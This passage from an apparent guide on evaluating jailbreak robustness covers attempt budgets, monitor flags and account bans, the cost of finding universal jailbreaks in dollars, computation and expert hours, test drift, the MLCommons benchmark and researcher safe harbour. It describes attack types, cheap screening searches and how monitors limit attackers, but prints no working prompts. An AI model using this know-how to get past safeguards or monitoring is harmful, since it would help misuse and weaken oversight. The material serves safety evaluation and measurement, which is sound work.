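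Company testers know the real thresholds, so they could publish the ASR and the share of ordinary accounts wrongly flagged or banned at the deployed setting, without revealing the setting. Publishing both numbers for a few stricter and more lenient settings would help readers judge whether the company chose sensibly. An outside evaluator with confidential access could confirm that one of the published pairs of numbers comes from the deployed setting.

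The most reusable result is a log of each attempt's outcome, monitor score and place in the account's history. Anyone can then choose a score threshold and a flag limit, cut each history where the account would have closed, and count what the attacker had obtained by then. This keeps the flags in their original order, so it doesn't depend on the independence assumption. To cover larger flag limits, the test has to keep running after the strictest rule would have stopped it. The log works best for attacks that send the same prompts regardless of the consequences. An attacker who changes approach after a warning would have produced a different history, and testing that requires enforcing the rules during the run.

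## Money, computing and expert time as budgets

A budget of 50 target calls counts every call equally, although a long prompt to a large model can cost thousands of times as much as a short one to a small model. It also leaves out anything the attacker does between calls. Some evaluators therefore measure effort in dollars, computation or hours of expert work. Any of these can be used as a limit, for example by ending a test when the attacker has spent $500. More often, evaluators fix the result the attacker has to reach, such as a universal jailbreak, and report how much effort it took.

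A call limit can hide differences in how much effort an attack takes. In an example from *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), two models receive a request for a defamatory article about a public figure. One writes it immediately, and the other refuses nine times before complying. With a limit of ten calls, both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, though the second took ten times the effort. In computer security, engineers rate a system by its work factor, the amount of computing an attacker needs to break it. Ehghaghi and colleagues want jailbreak testers to do the same, because an attack that is possible may still take more resources than it is worth.

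### What it cost FAR.AI to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard of July 2026 puts a price on breaking each model. Its technical paper, *AI Security Leaderboard*, describes 67 techniques that the team collected: 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add something around it, 17 transform the text or turn it into other media, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The team mostly adapted public techniques rather than copying prompts word for word, because companies patch prompts that circulate widely. The techniques combine in more than 100 million valid ways. The team sampled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced attacker chose 500.

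FAR.AI used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Trying every combination on every request and all four models would have taken more than two million attempts. Instead, FAR.AI screened the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain, and dropped those that failed a stage.

| Stage | Harmful requests per domain | Share that must succeed |
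|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

A combination counted as a universal jailbreak for a model if it passed the third stage in at least one domain. The headline price is the money FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks that random search found. The price was about $58 each for the 63 on Grok 4.5 and $278 each for the 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which implies total spending of roughly $3,700 and $5,000.

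FAR.AI wrote in its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that the $58 attack worked "across every domain we tested". The paper doesn't support that, because a jailbreak needed to pass in only one domain and none passed in biology on Grok 4.5.

Dividing the bill by the number of finds is a crude estimate, because an attacker needs one jailbreak, not 63, and many of the 63 may be versions of the same idea. FAR.AI therefore also estimated the expected cost for an attacker who works through the combinations in random order and stops at the first reliable one:

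expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × redundancy

The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. A combination that passes gets 103 attempts in all, enough to tell with reasonable confidence whether a jailbreak works 85% of the time or 75%. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful combinations share no techniques and rises as they share more.

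Suppose an attempt costs two cents and 10% of combinations survive the first eight requests. Each combination then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts on average. If one combination in 50 is universal, the attacker needs about 875 attempts. A redundancy factor of 2 raises that to 1,750 attempts, which cost $35.

These are FAR.AI's estimates for the two weaker models, with and without the cheap first screen:

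| Domain | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, unscreened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, unscreened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The price depends heavily on how sensibly the attacker spends. Skipping the screen multiplies the price by about five to seven on Grok 4.5 and by six to eleven on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.5 was still always the cheapest of the four models to break when FAR.AI varied the other settings, so the ranking of the models looks solid.

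The ranking of domains within a model is much less stable. On Grok 4.5, cyber was the cheapest domain by simple division, at $24, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four domains where FAR.AI found anything. The many cyber jailbreaks may have been mostly near-copies of one another, which could explain the reversal.

### Why $14,200 is a lower bound

Random search found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula would divide by zero. FAR.AI instead applies the 3 ÷ n rule and assumes about three successes in a pool of the same size. An attacker would then have to search about a third of the pool on average before finding one, which FAR.AI estimates would cost about $14,200. The real cost could be much higher, and if the pool contains no universal jailbreak, no amount of spending on it will find one.

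FAR.AI says with 95% confidence that an attacker "will have to spend at least" that much. This is slightly too strong, because the formula gives an average. If the average cost is $14,200 and each combination is equally likely to work, about one attacker in ten will succeed after spending $1,420 or less.

FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. These attacks can be particularly effective against the strongest models. Gleave says in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. A good adaptive attack might break Claude Fable 5 for less than $14,200 or for far more, but the leaderboard doesn't test this.

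The figure is the same for all twelve pairs of model and domain where the search found nothing, although the formula uses each model's own price. It is also the same with and without the screen, which should make the search up to thirteen times cheaper when nearly every combination fails its first eight requests. FAR.AI may have applied one common ceiling. Whatever the reason, the figure is a rough order of magnitude and can't be used to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

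### Costs that the price leaves out

FAR.AI's formula has no term for bans, new accounts or labour. The launch post acknowledges that an attacker who goes from model to model may attract enough attention for security staff to catch them, but the price calculation leaves out this risk.

The first stage of the search alone sent 40 requests for each of the 1,000 random combinations, or 40,000 per model. That is at least 630 requests for every universal jailbreak found on Grok 4.5 and 2,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the invented product that closes an account at its tenth flag, even a monitor that caught only one attempt in ten would close about six accounts for each jailbreak found on Grok 4.5 and 22 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $58 cost therefore assumes that the account stays open throughout the search.

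The price also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took a team of researchers to build. FAR.AI says the figure measures how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for one on a market. It also excludes the pay of the expert who chose the 500 other combinations. On Grok 4.5, the expert's combinations were about twelve times as likely to be universal as the random ones, so a skilled attacker would probably spend much less money on calls but much more of their own time.

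The estimated dollar cost of a jailbreak can change even when the safeguards don't. If a company halves the price of its model, the estimate also halves. A model that reasons at length before refusing costs more to attack than one that refuses in a sentence, even if both refuse equally often. Filters that act early may make attempts cheaper. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests to Claude Fable 5 without any jailbreak, the developer interface rejected every one before the model produced an answer to bill for. Testers who report dollar costs should also publish the number of calls and tokens and the date of the price list, so that others can recalculate.

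FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, avoids these problems by setting no price. Under version 1.0, a developer should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no "known or readily discoverable" jailbreak built from the listed techniques reliably gets dangerous help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence, including monitors that read the model's reasoning, internal activity and answers. It says a model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but one that fails it lacks defences that other developers already use.

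The standard still needs a search budget, because "readily discoverable" is undefined until someone specifies how much searching to do. A model that passes after 1,000 random combinations could fail after 100,000. One option, subject to the reservations above, is to use FAR.AI's cost bands, which rate a safeguard as weak below $500 and strong above $5,000.

### Counting computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, because these don't depend on the attacker's hardware or on anyone's price list. They estimate the operations needed for a model to process a piece of text as

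operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. Some attacks also work backwards through the model to see how a change in the prompt would affect the answer, which costs about twice as much. They add up the work of the target, the judge and any model that helps the attacker. Then they plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent so far, and read off the point where the share reaches half.

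They compared three types of attack, with up to ten steps per request. One applies ready-made templates, and another uses a language model to reword the request after each failure. The third is a gradient search, which uses the target's internal workings to choose a string of tokens. Each step of the gradient search gets only one answer from the target, so it looks the same as a template attack if only calls are counted. But each step also tests 128 candidate strings, which takes far more computation.

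The results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 on 200 HarmBench requests show how much the type of attack matters. Computation is measured in trillions of operations.

| Model size (parameters) | Gradient search: computation to reach 50% | Gradient search: ASR after ten steps | Templates: computation to reach 50% | Templates: ASR after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
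| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

Breaking the largest model takes 20 times as much computation as breaking the smallest with gradient search, but less than three times as much with templates. An attacker would use templates, so the larger model is much less safe than the gradient results alone suggest. Safety training can also make one attack harder and another easier. A version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training took slightly more computation to break with templates than the original did, but the extra training raised the attack success rate of gradient search from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of attacks in natural language and so didn't prepare the model for strings of odd tokens.

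Some of the measured computation comes from the tester's judge model, which an attacker could avoid using by reading the answers. The judge has eight billion parameters and processes long inputs. By the paper's formula and average text lengths, it accounts for about 99% of the computation in a template attempt on the smallest Qwen model and about 90% on the largest. Because judging adds a fixed amount of computation, a template attempt on the largest model takes only slightly more computation than one on the smallest, which makes the models look more alike than they are.

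The totals also look too low. Based on the formula and the stated lengths, a single template attempt on the smallest model takes about 32 trillion operations, four times the amount reported for reaching half of the requests. The gap would make sense if the lengths were in characters instead of tokens, and the comparisons between models would then still hold.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a developer doesn't need perfect robustness if attacks take enough resources to deter realistic attackers. Their own running times show that these models are far from meeting that standard. Gradient search took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. A twentyfold difference in computing time won't deter attackers when the higher figure is three minutes.

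A FLOP budget is harder to apply to closed models, because the formula needs the parameter count, which companies generally don't publish. The study includes no closed model and uses Qwen3 8B as a stand-in. Strings found on another open model worked on 15% of requests to the stand-in, and further searching didn't help.

A more basic objection is that FLOPs don't measure an attacker's risk of detection. Someone who runs a long gradient search on their own computer and sends the company one finished prompt uses a lot of computation but gives the monitor only one chance to detect the attack. Someone who tries 50 templates on the live service uses little computation but gives the monitor 50 chances. The first attack is harder when measured in FLOPs, but the second is much more likely to get an account closed.

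Boreiko and colleagues count FLOPs in their test of natural-looking prompts, but they acknowledge that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would register as an attack with zero computation. Computation is therefore most useful as a budget for attackers who search on their own copy of an open-weight model.

### Hours of expert work

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, compares how long the institute's experts took to break two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, while breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and the two attacks worked about equally well.

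According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the report, published in December 2025, was the Institute's first public overview after two years of testing. The Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then, so a seven-hour result meant only that the system took longer to break. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer, and warns that a compliant answer may still be inaccurate or too technical for a novice to use.

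The same team's times varied widely by model and type of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that month, Davies (2025) said that one model took about five hours to break on biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful ones. Recent models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. A single time would not show these differences, just as FAR.AI's headline price does not show that its random search found nothing in biology.

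Expert hours reflect the thinking needed to invent an attack, which calls and dollars miss. They are also easy for non-specialists to understand. But Davies, who works at the Institute, called attack time "a pretty rough metric", and measurements of it are very hard to repeat.

One reason is luck. Suppose one expert attacks each of two models that are equally hard to break, and each search has the same chance of succeeding in every minute. One search will still take at least ten times as long as the other about 18% of the time. About 5% of the time it will take at least 42 times as long, which is the gap between ten minutes and seven hours. Real searches aren't this random, and the Institute's gap has a good explanation, since a known attack worked on one system and not on the other. But a tenfold difference between companies, with one timed search for each, would be fairly weak evidence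 that one company's model is harder to break.

Experts also get faster with experience, because what they learn from breaking one model speeds up their next search. Davies says his team builds more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A jailbreak that took an experienced team seven hours in 2025 might have taken the same team 20 hours a year earlier, so the fortyfold difference may understate how much the safeguards improved.

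The ten-minute figure has the opposite problem, because it leaves out the time somebody else spent discovering the weakness before it became public. Budgets measured in FLOPs have the same flaw. Leaving out the discovery time is reasonable if the attacker can use public material under the threat model.

Another team would also have to measure time the same way. It could count only time at the keyboard, or also time spent building tools, waiting for answers and reading them. Three people working for two hours could count as two hours or six. The Institute's report gives the hours but not the number of calls, so a reader can't work out how many flags the search would have raised.

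Having several experts attack the same model separately, and counting their unsuccessful searches, would give a more reliable figure. Five experts with a limit of 20 hours each could spend 100 hours on one strong model and one domain, and this expense is presumably why published times usually describe a single search.

### One search in three units

Which of two systems is harder to break can depend on whether effort is measured in calls, dollars or hours. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person looks for a universal jailbreak by testing one candidate at a time on eight harmful requests.

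System A charges one cent per call, and the person finds a jailbreak on the 375th candidate, spending one minute reading per candidate. System B charges 25 cents per call and gives long answers that take three minutes each to read, but the person finds a jailbreak on the 50th candidate. System A's monitor flags 1% of calls and System B's flags 25%. Both companies close an account at its tenth flag.

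| Measure | System A | System B | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target calls | 3,000 | 400 | A |
| Bill for the calls | $30 | $100 | B |
| Expert time | 6.25 hours | 2.5 hours | A |
| Bill plus time at $60 an hour | $405 | $250 | A |
| Accounts closed during the search | 3 | 10 | B |

The same search could support a press release calling System A more than seven times as secure, based on the first row, or one calling System B more than three times as secure, based on the second.

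Which row matters depends on the attacker. For a person working alone by hand, time matters most and System A is the harder target. If a script and a judge model do the reading, the attack takes almost no human time, the bill for calls becomes the main cost, and System B is harder. An attacker with only one account can make about 1,000 calls on System A before the ban, a third of the search, but only 40 on System B, a tenth of the search.

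Product changes also affect the rows differently. If System B's company cut its price to five cents a call, the bill would fall to $20, and System A would become more expensive to attack than System B with no change to the safeguards. If System B's company retrained its monitor and the flag rate fell to 5%, the attacker would lose about two accounts instead of ten, while the calls, the bill and the hours stayed the same.

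## Repeating a test while the deployed system changes

A company can retrain a monitor, replace a classifier or update a model without renaming anything. Someone who repeats a jailbreak test three months later and gets a different attack success rate (ASR) has to work out whether the model, the safeguards around it or the test itself has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on managing updates to rented models, notes that providers change a model's parameters, safety policies and serving software while developers keep calling the same address. It cites a measurement in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. Either a change in how the model formats its code or a loss of programming skill could cause a drop like that, so the figures alone don't identify the cause.

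### What can change between two runs

| What changes | Effect on a repeated test | What the tester can keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Refusals become firmer or weaker, sometimes for only one type of input | A dated version, if the provider offers one, or a downloaded model |
| Classifiers | Prompts that worked last month fail, or the reverse | Nothing on a live product |
| System prompt | The product's hidden instructions allow more or less | The whole text on a developer interface, nothing in a chat app |
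| Sampling randomness | The same prompt gets a different answer | The settings and random seed, where the interface allows it |
| Judge version | The same answer gets a different verdict | An open-weight judge with fixed settings |
| Enforcement rules | The account closes earlier or later | Only the rules in a simulation |

A new model version can resist one kind of attack better and another kind worse. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases in two rounds of testing. Between the rounds, the overall ASR of the GPT models rose by 8%. It rose by 18% for prompts that included images but fell by 4% for text alone, so a tester who used only text would have reported that the newer model was safer. The Claude models also got worse, by 10%, but were still the safest of the four families.

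Classifiers can change faster than models. Anyone who ran the same prompts on Claude Fable 5 before and after Anthropic changed its cyber and biology classifiers tested two different systems, even though the model name was the same. The tester's account history can also affect the results. If the first run made Anthropic's detection more sensitive for that account, the second run will get stricter treatment even if Anthropic has changed nothing.

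On the tester's side, the judge's settings can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) ran four attacks on five open-weight models and varied the randomness of the judge's verdicts. They counted a jailbreak as consistent only if the judge rated it harmful ten times in a row. Raising the judge's randomness from zero to 1.0 cut the score of an attack that works through conversation from 86% to 32%, and the other combinations of attack, model and judge fell by at least 15 percentage points.

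The ten-in-a-row rule magnifies the effect, because if the judge calls a response harmful 90% of the time, it will call it harmful ten times in a row only 35% of the time. The test set also had only ten prompts. A tester can remove this source of drift just by setting the judge's randomness to zero and recording that setting.

Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing the target model's randomness setting changed the attack success rate by at most 18 points, in no consistent direction, and concluded that testers need not report the setting. That's poor advice for a test that will be repeated, because 18 points is larger than many of the changes the second run is meant to detect. They also found that some models gave varying answers even when set to pick the most likely token every time, so fixing the setting reduces the variation but doesn't always remove it.

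If testers save every response, they can separate the effects of a change in the judge from those of a change in the product. They run the new judge on the old responses, and any difference from the old verdicts comes from the judge. Nguyen and colleagues note that judges can be compared fairly only if they score the same responses.

### Telling drift from noise

Two runs of an unchanged system rarely give identical results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates how much apparent drift is only noise and, when it detects no change, states how large a change it could have missed. A jailbreak tester can estimate the noise by running the test twice on the same day, when the system has had little time to change.

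*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, suggests a simple statistic for comparing versions:

drift = requests whose outcome changed ÷ all requests

Drift can reveal changes that the ASR hides. If ten of 100 requests start to succeed and ten others stop, drift is 20% while the ASR stays the same. But if two runs on the same day already differ on 18% of requests, a drift of 20% is little evidence of an update. Drift also ignores changes within an outcome. If a model used to give a vague harmful answer and now gives a precise one, both count as "answered", so *RADE* recommends scoring the content as well.

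The direction of the changes helps to show whether the system really became more or less safe. Suppose eight of 100 requests went from failure to success and two went the other way, which raises the ASR by six points. If the system had not changed, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a change. With 200 requests and a split of sixteen to four, the ASR still rises by six points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

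If none of 100 requests changed outcome after an update, the 3 ÷ n rule implies that the update could still have changed the outcome for up to 3% of similar requests.

The attempt budget affects how easy it is to detect drift. Suppose an update doubles the chance of success per try from 2% to 4%. With one try per request, the ASR rises by only two points. With 30 tries it rises from 45% to 71%, and with 100 tries from 87% to 98%. A test meant to detect drift should therefore include a budget at which the attack succeeds on roughly half of the requests, as well as the budget that matches the product.

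Testers should also check each category of harm separately. In experiments that gave models a controlled amount of harmful training, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a change that a single overall score would have missed, because it was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. But checking more categories raises the chance of a false alarm. If eleven categories are unchanged and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 43%. Testers should therefore rerun any category that looks worse, using new samples, before reporting a regression.

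### Three designs for a repeatable test

The simplest design is to save a set of prompts and send them to the live product every few months. This tests the real system, including hidden classifiers and instructions that no outsider could copy. But the prompts stay the same, so a company that patches those prompts will look safer than it is. The tester also can't tell which part of the system caused a change in the results, and the company may close the tester's account before the study ends.

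Testers can instead build a local copy of the product. They download an open-weight model and add the product's length cap, an attempt budget and a simulated monitor that ends the run after a certain number of flags. Anyone with the same files and settings can repeat the test years later and get nearly the same result. The copy leaves out the company's own classifiers, and its ban rule is a guess because companies don't publish theirs. If the product runs on a closed model, the copy also has to use a different model.

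In a live test with permission, the provider agrees to the attacks, the number of requests and the accounts, and can tell the tester which versions are running. Only this design can measure the real ban rules without guesswork. However, the provider can refuse a second test or prepare for one it knows is coming.

| Design | What others can repeat | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts to a live product | The prompts, the attempt budget and the judging | Attackers who adapt, the cause of any change, and often the full effect of bans |
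| Local copy with simulated limits | Almost everything | The provider's classifiers, real ban rules and, for closed products, the model itself |
| Live test with permission | The procedure, if the provider agrees again | Ordinary treatment, if the provider exempts or prepares for the tester |

The local copy also serves as a control for the live test. In an invented example, a tester sends 100 archived prompts to a product in March and again in June, and the ASR rises from 20% to 32%. On the same days, the tester runs the prompts on a downloaded model whose files haven't changed, and its ASR rises from 40% to 51%. The downloaded model can't have become less safe, so something in the test has changed, perhaps the judge. If that change affects both systems equally, it accounts for about 11 points of the product's 12-point rise. The tester can check this assumption by reading some of the responses.

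For a permitted live test, the tester should ask the provider to enforce its normal rules on the test accounts and restore those accounts afterwards. Exempting the accounts from bans would protect the tester but remove one of the safeguards from the test.

### The MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops shared AI benchmarks, has tried to make jailbreak tests repeatable by fixing and documenting every step. It published version 0.5 in October 2025 and version 1.0 a year later. In between, version 0.7 was only a classification of single-message attacks. Both benchmark releases use a paired design. Each harmful request goes to a model once in plain form and again inside a jailbreak, and the same judge scores both responses. The difference is the Resilience Gap:

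Resilience Gap = unsafe rate under attack − unsafe rate without an attack

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers eight open-weight models and 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. Across the models, 11.08% of responses to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Attacks that used role play or ready-made templates drew unsafe responses most often, 35.7% of the time. The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests.

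These negative gaps may mean that the larger models are robust, but MLCommons mentions other possible causes. A model may not understand a request disguised in code, for example, or the judge may not understand the answer. Developers may also have trained a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. Testers could check for this by putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks.

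The gap for text models fell from 19.8 points in version 0.5 to 7.57 in version 1.0. As MLCommons says, this drop isn't evidence that models became safer, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all differed between the two releases. The three small models in version 1.0 had a gap close to the earlier average, so much of the drop probably comes from testing more large models. To show progress, MLCommons would have to test at least one model under both versions.

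MLCommons' test changed even within a single release. MLCommons selected ten models but lost two shortly afterwards, when the company hosting them changed its catalogue. One attack also turned out to use one of the tested models, which may have exaggerated that model's gap. MLCommons reported both problems and plans to check for such overlaps before running the next version.

The judge is a bigger weakness. On 859 responses that people had labelled, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones as safe and marked 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Those error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because a judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of all safe responses would report an unsafe rate of about 37.9% even for a perfectly safe model, and the benchmark reported 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled set presumably had a higher share of difficult cases than the full test. Readers therefore can't use the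 published error rates to correct the reported unsafe rates, and the size of the error in those rates is unknown. MLCommons warns against treating them as precise and relies instead on grades that compare each model with a reference model, but it concedes that judge errors may not cancel out evenly in that comparison.

Another limitation is that one person labelled all but the first 40 responses. Nine people labelled those 40 and agreed well on whether each was unsafe (0.88 on a reliability scale).

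The results for individual kinds of harm are based on few responses. Eight models each answered 24 requests, so each unsafe rate without an attack is based on 192 responses. The lowest rate, 1.56% for violent crime, represents three unsafe responses, and a fourth would have raised it by about half a percentage point.

The benchmark also doesn't cover the limits a deployed product places on attackers. Each attack is one message with no earlier conversation, so there are no retries after a refusal and no account history for a monitor to examine. The 18.65% is a share of responses, so it is closer to a single-try success rate than to ASR@B. An attacker who tried eleven methods on the same request, each with an independent 18.65% chance, would succeed at least once about 90% of the time. The real figure would be lower because requests and models differ in difficulty, but still above 18.65%.

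MLCommons tests single-message attacks because they need only the public prompt box, and it calls them one of the most practical and persistent ways to attack deployed models. It runs paired tests without a conversation history, which makes the effect of the jailbreak easier to isolate. It left out conversations, images and software tools because they would need different assumptions about access and different ways of scoring. It also left out closed models for now, because open-weight models let it control who keeps a copy of its prompts and because companies' terms of service may forbid adversarial testing. These choices are reasonable for a first version and make the result easier to repeat, but they also make it most relevant to someone building on an open-weight model and least relevant to a chat service with bans.

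### Prompt sets that go out of date

Archived prompts lose their value as companies patch them, developers train on them and attackers invent new methods. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) compares this with datasets for detecting computer break-ins, some of which researchers used for more than a decade although they were obsolete within two years. It also hypothesizes that models could improve on a benchmark just by learning its format, without seeing the questions. If so, keeping the questions secret won't be enough to prevent such gains.

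In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Johns Hopkins University propose making the prompt set easy to replace. They start from 200 HarmBench requests and run existing jailbreak attacks on four small open-weight development models to produce a large pool of prompts. They then try every prompt on all four models and keep the ones that work on the most models. They can send this fixed set to any other model. When new attacks or models appear, they rerun the process and get a new set with little human work.

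The selected single-message prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against models not used to build the set, compared with 53.1% for prompts picked at random from the same pool and 18.4% for the plain HarmBench requests. So prompts that break several small models tend to break others, including larger and closed ones. The 81.8% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary attack succeeds, because the researchers chose the prompts for their strength.

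Stronger prompts can be less informative, because a prompt that jailbreaks every model can't show which one is safer. Zhang and colleagues measured how many pairs of models each set of prompts could tell apart, counting a pair as separated when the margins of error around the two success rates didn't overlap. The strongest set separated 71.1% of pairs and covered only 77.5% of the original requests. Picking the best prompts for each request in turn lowered the success rate to 73.3% but separated 84.4% of pairs and covered every request. That set suits a repeated test better, since the tester is looking for differences.

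Each new edition breaks the comparison with the last, because a higher ASR may only mean that the prompts got stronger. The remedy is to run an old and a new model on both editions, as in this invented example:

| | First edition of the prompts | Second edition of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 55% |
| New model | 10% | 50% |

Someone who compared the old model's 30% on the first edition with the new model's 50% on the second would conclude that safety had got worse, although the new model did better on both editions. It did better by 20 points on the first edition but only five on the second, which suggests that its developer mostly fixed attacks that were already public. If the provider has retired the old model, the tester needs an open-weight model to include in every round.

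A tester could also renew a test by drawing a new random sample of 1,000 each time from the combinations that FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* describes. The samples would be comparable on average, and a company couldn't pass by patching the previous thousand prompts. The collection would still become outdated as attackers develop new techniques.

Renewing a test also depends on being able to rebuild attacks from published descriptions, and MLCommons could not reproduce some of the success rates in the original papers. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks. The rebuilt attacks' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but individual rates differed from the published rates by an average of 5.7 points in either direction.

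### Openness and misuse

Publishing every prompt makes a test easy to check, but it also gives attackers working jailbreaks and lets developers train on the test. Published jailbreaks are most dangerous for open-weight models, because their makers can't patch copies people have already downloaded.

MLCommons withholds its exact attacks, the prompts they produce, its code and the details of its judge. It publishes the general types of attack, the scoring rules, the judge's error rates and combined results. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can see the rest under controlled conditions, and so far one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. MLCommons treats each decision to publish as irreversible and assesses it by the worst realistic harm.

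It also withholds each model's results for each kind of harm, partly because it can't yet give reliable margins of error. It never expects to publish each model's results for chemical and similar weapons, because they could show attackers which model to use. Experts told MLCommons that each model's results for child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to abuse, and it hopes to publish those in future versions. The harm from publishing a result depends on who would use it, so a single rule for all subjects would be too crude.

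This seems a sensible compromise for a benchmark that people will use for years, but outsiders can't repeat version 1.0 and have to trust MLCommons or its reviewers. A reviewer from a member organisation is also less independent than one with no connection to the project. MLCommons could strengthen the arrangement by publishing a hash of the withheld files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. A later reviewer could then confirm that they had the prompts used for the published result.

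Using both public and private prompts also lets testers detect whether a developer has trained its model on the test. MLCommons' main safety benchmark, AILuminate, has a public practice set and a private official one. If a model refuses the public requests much more often than similar private ones, its developer may have trained on the public set. The jailbreak benchmark currently draws its requests from the practice set, although MLCommons plans to switch.

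### Permission and safe harbour

Independent testers who send harmful requests to a live product usually break its usage policy, whatever their purpose. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that companies often claimed to support independent research without stating what testing they would allow. Enforcement was uneven, and often lax at OpenAI, but researchers couldn't know in advance whether they would lose an account. Meta's Llama models were popular partly because researchers could download them and test them without risking an account.

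Two years later, MLCommons cites companies' terms of service as one reason it tests only open-weight models. The policies so shift public evidence towards models that people can download and away from the products with the most users.

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who follow certain rules. Many software companies offer one to researchers who look for security holes, but the 2024 paper found that AI companies' safe harbours covered traditional problems, such as access to other people's accounts, and not jailbreaks. It proposed that AI companies commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a technical one, which would protect them from account suspension. The technical one may matter more to someone who needs to run 10,000 harmful requests every quarter, because a suspension stops the test immediately.

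The situation had improved only partly by August 2026. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, of the research programme MATS, write that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies pay for reports of jailbreaks that give help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but researchers must be accepted into the company's reporting programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", so people outside its programme can't repeat a test when the person who ran it can't describe it.

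Anthropic's newer programme is more open, but it covers only cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 and pays nothing. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their security reporting programmes. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and got only an automatic reply.

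Gleave and Barton-Cooper, who both report jailbreaks, ask for fairly modest changes. Non-disclosure agreements would cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period ends. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected companies. Companies would accept reports all year and publish how they judge severity. Later, an independent clearing house would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company at once, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988.

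Most of these rules protect someone who has already found a jailbreak. They don't clearly permit the weeks of failed attempts needed to measure a success rate. A safe harbour would have to cover those attempts, and could do so by registering the tester, the accounts, the dates and a maximum number of requests in advance. Registration would also largely answer a company's reasonable objection that criminals would claim to be researchers. Because the company would know about the test beforehand, it should agree not to change the safeguards for those accounts.

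### Records to keep for each run

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) lists the minimum an auditor needs from the MLCommons benchmark: a manifest of the requests, judge configuration and scoring rules, details of the hardware and software, and a log of every prompt and response with times, model versions, attack settings and hashes. A test of a deployed product needs more records, because accounts and hidden safeguards also affect the result.

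| Record | What to save | What it lets someone do later |
|---|---|---|
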